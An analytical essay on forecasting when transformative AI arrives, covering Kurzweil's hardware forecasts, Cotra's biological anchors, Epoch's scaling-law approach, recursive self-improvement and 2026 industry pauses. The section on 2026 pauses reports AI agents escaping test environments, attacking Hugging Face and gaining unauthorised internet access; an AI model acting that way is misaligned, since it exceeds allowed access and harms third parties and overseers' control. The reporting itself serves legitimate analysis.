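In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power from the connections between its cells. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020.

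A single H100 chip runs at about ten times Moravec's figure. In 2025, $1,000 spent on H100s bought about one five-hundredth of the speed Kurzweil had forecast for that price, counted in 16-bit operations.

Both men estimated the speed needed to run a mind, not the compute needed to train one. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong by ignoring training, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the debate.

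The computing power needed to run an AI still limits how many AI workers the world could support. In *A compute-based framework*, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the median estimate in a 2020 study by Joseph Carlsmith. He calculates that all the AI hardware of 2023 could have run at most about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of around 3 billion. Developers could therefore meet a training requirement long before they had enough chips to replace most workers.

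### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She focused on *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI's guide to her report describes six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors, about how much computing power training such an AI would require. The table gives her median requirement under each hypothesis, using 2020 methods.

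| Anchor | What the requirement is based on | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
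| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over months or years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in 32 years. That is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times the brain figure, which allows for machines that learn far less efficiently than children.

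The three horizon anchors depend on how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. In simplified form,

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but a model that runs a business might need months of experience to get feedback on a strategy, and training needs enough computing power to cover all of that experience. Cotra estimates that medium-horizon training requires about 3,000 times as much computing power as short-horizon training, and that long-horizon training requires 10 million times as much as short-horizon training.

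For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 of these animals alive at any time, their nervous systems together performed 10^25 FLOP per second. Over a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the total as 10^45, 10,000 times what Cotra's figures produce. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10^40 instead. That correction would matter little, because at tenfold growth a year it moves the forecast date by about nine months.

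Cotra gave the three horizon anchors a combined weight of 65% and the other three a combined 25%. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six are much too low. Epoch AI puts the median of her anchors at about 10^34.4 FLOP.

To turn the computing requirement into a date, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until 2040. After that, growth would slow until a run cost 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. By 2022, she had moved her own median to 2040.

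The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, and training runs would reach them decades apart if compute grows slowly. In 2022, Epoch AI projected that, without efficiency gains, the largest training run would pass the lowest anchor in 2030, the median one in 2046 and the highest in 2072. The 95% interval for the median anchor was 2039 to 2060.

### How Cotra's inputs fared

Alexander's 2026 review compares Cotra's assumptions with later data, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox graded Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which accounts for AI systems' contribution to AI research. According to Alexander, the update moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Barnett gives 2040 for the updated model's default settings.

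| Quantity | Assumed growth per year | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

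Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test, but that nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need advances on several separate problems. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

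The forecast would still have been wrong if it had used Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7 times a year unchanged, because that would have raised the assumed growth in effective compute to only 4.7 times a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target with little room left for improvement, while methods for frontier models could still improve a lot.

Even 10.7 may be too low, because training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves 3- to 6-fold, for a combined growth of 15 to 30 times a year.

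The next table shows how much the error matters. It starts in mid-2020 from the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 and assumes steady growth, without the slowdown in spending or the limits on efficiency that Cotra includes.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
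| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the whole disagreement between the anchors amounts to 13 years. If growth slows, the later dates spread out again.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson assumes that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so this judgement lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 methods. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and the average across a range of scenarios was 2030.

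The 2030 date therefore depends on better measurements and on a guess about what share of research AI could already do. Crox acknowledged that this share is hard to measure and thought any figure from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

### Objections to brain-based requirements

Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation the brain uses is no guide to how much a machine needs, because the two may work in completely different ways. As an analogy, he notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the arrival of AGI by asking when computers would first have 20 watts of power. He expects researchers to find new methods that make brain-based estimates irrelevant, probably before developers could afford that much computing power.

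Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra did not make about how developers will build transformative AI. He accepts that her report gives no reason to abandon a shorter forecast that rests on other evidence. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he adds that he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date.

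Evolution produced human intelligence, so a search on the same scale might do so again, and 10^41 FLOP could serve as a rough upper bound on the computing power needed. An upper bound implies only that the capability should arrive not much later than some year. It does not by itself justify Cotra's weighted median, which also needs the anchors to be reasonable central estimates. The true requirement could also be higher than 10^41 FLOP, because that total counts only the computation in nervous systems, and repeating evolution would require simulating an environment too.

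The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restates Moore's law. He argued that if computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it. Alexander replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when they will be able to afford enough, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. The second part of his reply is circular, because the model was supposed to estimate when AGI will arrive. A better reply is that recent growth in training compute has come mostly from larger budgets.

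Nostalgebraist correctly noted, almost in passing, that the model's forecast of algorithmic efficiency rested on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast turned out to be the model's most damaging input.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for rates such as hardware price improvements and efficiency gains. If the requirement is 11 orders of magnitude away, growth of 3.6 times a year gives a wait of about 20 years, but a forecaster who thinks anything from 3 to 11 times is plausible should allow for 11 to 23 years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Hobbhahn expected faster efficiency gains, and his version of the model had a median of 2036.

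The date changes even more when other people choose the inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about spending, hardware and efficiency. Using their answers with Cotra's computing requirements moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, kept her other inputs but replaced the requirements with ones he found more reasonable, which gave a date of about 2030.

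### The 2026 dispute over the method

Alexander takes the corrected model as evidence for this kind of forecasting. Cotra predicted that compute would drive progress and that progress would be smooth and measurable, and her critics were mostly wrong about both. He thinks her model would have given a valuable forecast six years in advance with correct growth rates. He also finds that the choice of anchors hardly matters. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

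Critics reply that the errors cancelled out by luck. They argue that an average of bad guesses is informative only if the method behind them has some connection with the truth, and they see no connection between the computation inside ancient worms and the computation needed to train an AI. They add that estimating this requirement was always the hard part, and that later forecasters who built on Cotra's model replaced her anchors with their own estimates.

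The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. Alexander sees the gains from extra inference compute since 2024 as a change in the pace of progress within the same general approach. His critics see the use of extra inference compute as the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected, since it lets developers improve models without the usual increase in training compute.

The critics are right on the most important point, that Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI can't be confirmed until someone builds it. Alexander judges the corrected date by how well it matches what people now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts. The evidence does confirm Cotra's belief that effective compute would drive progress.

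Alexander tries to test the anchors with METR's time horizons. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so he rules out the short-horizon anchor. He also doubts that AI would need horizons of years, because employees who stay at a company for less than a year still do valuable work. However, METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs during training before it is possible to tell whether a change helped. A model could learn from quick feedback on short exercises and still complete long tasks, so METR's results are only weak evidence about Cotra's anchors.

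### Deriving a requirement from scaling laws

In their *direct approach*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch AI, estimate how much compute a model needs before nobody can tell its writing from a human expert's, without using the brain as a reference. Their central assumption, in Barnett's words, is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model writes mathematics papers that are indistinguishable from those of mathematicians, it must be at least as competent as they are, because any lack of competence would show in the papers.

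Scaling laws can then supply the requirement. The lower a model's reducible loss, the more text a perfect judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. Each token gives the judge a small amount of evidence, roughly equal on average to the reducible loss. To go from even odds to 99% certainty, the judge needs ln 99, or about 4.6 units of evidence. In simplified form,

tokens needed to detect the model = s × 4.6 ÷ reducible loss

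Here s is the *slowdown*, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge. The table applies this to a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, using the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| Slowdown | Reducible loss required | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect judge) | 0.0005 | 10^38 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6 × 10^26 |

These requirements span 11 orders of magnitude, almost as many as Cotra's anchors do. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a tenfold change in the slowdown, or in the length of the text, changes the requirement by a factor of about 400,000. The lowest requirement is close to the compute xAI used to train Grok 4, and the highest depends on the scaling law holding 14 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training compute.

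Barnett thinks that training a model with 2022 methods to imitate human texts longer than a typical scientific manuscript would probably take less than about 10^35 FLOP. This estimate allows for scientific writing being harder to learn than the general internet text in the Chinchilla experiments. He calls the figure a soft upper bound because developers might find a method that needs less computing power than imitating human writing.

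The weakest assumption is that a model is competent if a judge can't tell its writing from a human's. This inference is fairly sound if the judge is perfect, but meeting that standard takes an enormous amount of computing power. Using a human judge lowers the requirement to a feasible level, but a human can miss an error in a paper that looks right. Finished papers also leave out most of the failed attempts and experiments behind them, so a model could learn to write convincing reports of research without being able to do the research.

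Barnett's own May 2023 forecast allows for much of this uncertainty. He centred his estimate of the requirement on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. After accounting for regulation and other delays, he gave transformative AI a 34% chance of arriving before 2035 and a 43% chance before 2040. His main test for transformative AI was world economic growth of more than 30% in a year, which is much stricter than most definitions of AGI.

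### What no one has tested

No one has confirmed a compute threshold for general human-level ability. If effective compute reached 3 × 10^34 FLOP in the year a forecaster predicted, that would confirm the forecasts of spending, hardware and efficiency, but it would not show that 3 × 10^34 FLOP is enough for human-level ability.

If training compute passes an estimated threshold and the capability does not appear, that is evidence against the estimate. If the largest training run of 2026 uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and efficiency has improved threefold a year since mid-2020, its effective compute is about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is 160 times Cotra's lifetime anchor, and AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. This is only moderate evidence against the anchor, because Cotra gave each anchor a wide range around its median.

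The forecast for December 2036 depends heavily on whether measured efficiency gains apply to training a transformative model at all. If fast growth in compute lasts until 2030, the largest training run would use about 9 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2036. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better methods could reduce the compute needed by at most a factor of 1,000. With that limit, effective compute would reach 9 × 10^33 FLOP, about a third of the requirement. If efficiency instead improves threefold a year until 2030 and twofold a year afterwards, effective compute would reach about 6 × 10^37 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the requirement.

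## Allowing for AI-driven research and deliberate slowdowns

Forecasts of whether effective compute will reach a given requirement by 2036 use growth rates from a period when people did nearly all AI research and companies improved their models about as fast as they could. By December 2026, both conditions had begun to change.

A fitted growth rate reflects past conditions, such as how quickly laboratories hired researchers, how much hardware they gave them and how hard the next improvement was to find. Extending the rate for ten years makes sense only if those conditions stay roughly the same. If AI systems take over the research, efficiency could grow much faster on the same budget. If developers or governments decide to slow down, it could grow more slowly than technology and money allow. A forecaster could not determine the size of either effect by collecting more data from before the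 change.

### How research can speed itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which research raises algorithmic efficiency, better efficiency produces more capable models, and those models add to the research effort. People disagree about how strong this loop must be to count as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when there would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power.

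Diminishing returns work against the loop, because each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find. The *return to software research* measures how strong they are:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both growth rates are logarithmic. If efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, r is 1. If efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI systems work twice as fast. For the table, suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months.

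| Return (r) | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months taken by the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |

With a return of 0.5, growth slows and the fifth doubling is complete only after 31 years. With a return of 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many of them within 41 months, which can't happen in reality. Genewein and colleagues note that natural systems run into friction long before that point, so growth that starts this way usually ends up S-shaped. Nobody knows where the friction would begin for AI research.

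Estimates of r are rough because companies publish little about their research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, since efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.95, for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues also list other growth rates that would change the result. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research effort 3.3-fold, r is about 0.8. With Anson Ho's estimate of 10-fold efficiency gains and threefold growth in effort, r is about 2.1. The range therefore includes both fading and accelerating growth.

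### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so a return above 1 isn't enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

Capability is measured here in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for the loop of AI-driven research to sustain itself.

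They estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9%. When Anthropic released its coding agent in early 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Models then gained about 16 points on the index, and Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the benefit, and faster engineering raises total research effort by less than it raises an engineer's own output.

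Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on the assumed return. With a return of 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

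An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total compute falls only by about half, because the other step uses as much as before. Some steps can also only be improved so far. If a program already runs a chip at 50% of its top speed, improving the program can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that help pick apples, since agents have so far mostly found the easy improvements.

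AI might also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, especially work that software can't check.

### Experiments need hardware

The main objection to a rapid acceleration is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and they can't produce more chips by thinking. Experiments already took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If a laboratory gains a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them will have to wait to run experiments.

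Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons assumes the strictest version of this objection, in which efficiency growth depends only on experimental compute, however many AI researchers there are. Efficiency rises with that compute raised to the power 0.95, so if compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency grows about 4.6-fold. If compute grows only through better hardware, by a factor of 1.49 a year, efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.46.

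One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, stop failed runs earlier and write code that uses the hardware more efficiently. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for an experiment of a given quality. But the most useful experiments may have to grow with the models, because some improvements work only at large scale. It is unclear how far extra thinking can replace extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and compute was inconclusive.

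AI companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more chips. This eases the bottleneck, but only as fast as suppliers can build chip factories and data centres, so it is unlikely to accelerate AI progress within months.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

Most evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies that sell the models. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these companies' figures, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives OpenAI's count of how often its agents needed help. In September, Anthropic published its estimate of how much research Claude leads.

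| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as much by mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for one tested in April 2026 | Anthropic |
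| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which OpenAI's agents needed human help | More than half | OpenAI |

All five figures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster the models improved. "Leading" is also far from working alone, because people still supervise that work.

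METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on progress. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold increase in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

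METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. This is the best available evidence that the feedback loop has begun to affect progress, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

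The efficiency gains needed to double the pace of the index are another reason for caution. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If each index point keeps requiring the same proportional increase in effective compute, doubling the pace would take 225-fold growth a year. With training compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold. Gains that large are hard to believe for general-purpose methods. Some of the acceleration may come from training that helps most on tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks the index measures.

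Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 instead of a faster trend. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish between the two, and it is very weak evidence about the following nine years.

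### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

Developers also slowed some of their own work in 2026, mainly after AI agents got out of controlled test environments. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

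Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, chief executive Dario Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if security and safety work isn't far enough along. Smaller research projects continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, and that the company's products kept coming out on schedule.

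Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations away, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

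Both staff and executives at AI companies have publicly called for a slower pace. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of other large laboratories backed him. On 30 November, he proposed a law that would let the government block training runs or releases. OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next limit.

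By early December, none of this had led to new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as a way for large companies to burden smaller ones with costs. Trump has said that the United States won't slow AI development. Amodei himself calls pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

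### A delay is different from slower growth

If growth resumes at its old rate after a single six-week pause, every later milestone comes six weeks late, though chips that arrive during the pause may let the developer catch up. A rule that adds waiting time to every generation of models lowers the growth rate, so the delay grows over the decade.

The table starts from steady efficiency growth of threefold a year and assumes a new generation every six months. It also assumes no progress while a developer waits, so it shows the largest effect each wait could have.

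| Change | Years of progress made by December 2036 | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 59,000 times |
| One six-week pause | 9.9 | 52,000 times |
| A 14-day wait in every generation | 9.3 | 27,000 times |
| A 90-day wait in every generation | 6.7 | 1,600 times |

Waits matter more if model generations are shorter. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and at that pace a 14-day wait would take up a larger part of each cycle. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the true effect is smaller than the one in the table.

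OpenAI's completed pauses lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's current one is planned to last about as long, so they hardly matter for a forecast to 2036. A lasting slowdown would probably need a law covering all large developers in the United States and some arrangement with China, since a company that slows down alone can lose its lead to a competitor.

### Separate scenarios instead of one adjusted rate

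It is better to project AI-driven research and deliberate slowdowns separately, and give each a probability, than to raise the growth rate a little for one and lower it a little for the other. The combined forecast would describe a future that almost nobody expects.

The example below covers only algorithmic efficiency. In the scenario without a break, efficiency grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and twofold a year afterwards. The other scenarios halve or double these rates on a logarithmic scale, so fourfold growth becomes twofold or 16-fold.

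| Scenario | Probability | Growth in efficiency by December 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting slowdown from 2027 | 15% | 130 times |
| No lasting break | 45% | 16,000 times |
| Faster growth for three years, then back to trend | 30% | 1 million times |
| Faster growth for the whole decade | 10% | 270 million times |

The probabilities are judgements. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's findings at Anthropic justify giving more weight to some acceleration than those forecasters did. They are much weaker evidence for an acceleration that lasts ten years, because AI could run out of easy improvements or hardware for experiments long before then. The 15% for a lasting slowdown reflects strong support from the companies but little from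 the US government. A self-sustaining acceleration would exceed the figure in the last row until it reached some limit.

Averaging the four outcomes on a logarithmic scale gives growth of about 73,000 times, or 3.1 times a year. None of the scenarios comes close to that. If a capability needed a 100,000-fold gain, the averaged rate would imply that it would not arrive by 2036, but it has a 40% chance under the scenarios. An ordinary average, about 27 million times, is even less useful because nearly all of it comes from the scenario with a probability of 10%.

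The chances of acceleration and of a slowdown are connected, so forecasters should not estimate them separately and multiply them. Amodei proposes waiting periods because he expects AI to speed up AI research, and governments are more likely to act if that happens. In some futures, therefore, research accelerates in 2027 and regulators slow it down by 2030. A forecaster can add this sequence as a separate scenario, moving some probability to it from the two rows for faster growth.

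## Testing the method on past forecasts

Probabilities for scenarios ten years ahead deserve more trust if similar forecasts have come true before. A *backtest* checks a forecasting method against history. The forecaster picks a past date, fits a trend using only what had been published by then, and writes down a forecast with a range before looking at what happened. Repeating the test from many dates shows how large the errors usually are. Farmer and Lafond did this with 6,391 forecasts of technology costs.

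It is hard to keep hindsight out of a backtest. Few people tracked training compute in 2016, so anyone who backtests a forecast based on it today has chosen a quantity that turned out to matter. The forecaster can also pick starting years that make the trend look good. It helps to fix the forecasting rule in advance, apply it from every available starting date, and report the rules that failed as well as the one that worked.

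Long forecasts give few independent tests. Ten-year forecasts made in 2015 and 2016 cover nine of the same years, so testing the second mostly repeats the test of the first. Training compute began growing rapidly in about 2010, so there has been time for one complete ten-year test and part of another.

### A forecast from 2016 to 2026

Hardware performance per dollar would have been fairly easy to forecast in 2016. A forecaster who expected it to double every two years, in line with Moore's law, would have predicted a 23-fold gain over nine years. The actual gain between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025 was about 37-fold. Extrapolating from the older record of computing costs, which fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 a year until 2001, would have given a gain of 38-fold to 69-fold. Both methods come within a factor of two of the actual gain.

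Training compute would have been much harder to forecast. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012 and that Google's translation system of September 2016 took about 7 × 10^21, which implies growth of about 11-fold a year. The table projects compute forward from the translation system at three growth rates and compares the results with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the estimate in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* for the largest pretraining run of 2026.

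| Rule | Growth per year | Forecast for 2026 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware, flat budgets | 1.41 times | 2 × 10^23 | 6,000 times too low |
| Trend from 2012 to 2016 | 11 times | 2 × 10^32 | More than 100,000 times too high |
| Trend since 2010, measured later | 4 times | 7 × 10^27 | 6 times too high |

Only the third rule does well, and a forecaster in 2016 had no particular reason to choose it. Checking the cost could at least have led them to reject the second, since a run of that size would cost about $400 trillion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Even with impossible forecasts ruled out, the remaining range spans several orders of magnitude.

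A forecaster in 2016 who had the correct figure for compute could still have predicted very little about language models. Google's translation system was an LSTM, and the Transformer appeared only in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a loss curve to each architecture. If both curves held up to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a forecaster using the LSTM curve would have expected a reducible loss of about 0.61, while the Transformer curve gives 0.26. Nobody then could have used either number to predict which tasks a model would be able to do.

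A forecaster could have extended scores on the benchmarks of the time to predict better translation and better recognition of photographs and speech. But there was no rising score to extrapolate for writing a working program from a description, or for answering questions on both law and medicine with the same model. MMLU, which covers both subjects, didn't exist until 2020.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

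Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster to have used the growth of computing power to predict life decades ahead. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to grade its predictions.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Their ratings were 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57% (Armstrong, 2013).

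Kurzweil's own assessment was far more generous. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of his 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers rated 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. All the raters agreed on only five statements, which they judged false. These described three-dimensional phone calls and artificial touch that people would find fully convincing. One of the best-rated predictions was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

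The graders didn't score hardware and software separately. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware. By 2019, people could use speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, roughly as he had predicted. Computer makers were still using silicon chips, though he had expected carbon nanotubes to replace them. This is one reader's impression, but Kurzweil's central hardware forecast supports it.

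In 2025, $1,000 spent on H100 chips bought about one five-hundredth of the computing speed Kurzweil had forecast for 2020. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), estimates that computers in 2019 fell short of his forecast by a factor of about 1,000, but it uses an expensive Apple desktop for comparison, which offered little raw computing speed for its price. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy the speed he forecast in about 2041, two decades late.

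Kurzweil assumed that the growth rate would keep rising. A forecaster who extended the usual rate would have predicted hardware much more accurately, but would have had less reason to expect working translation software by 2019.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil defends his record by pointing to smooth trends such as the capacity of wireless communication, which doubles every 30 months. But a trend like that can continue for decades even if nobody wants the products he expected it to make possible, which seems to be what happened with many of his mistaken predictions about virtual reality.

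### Expert dates for human-level AI

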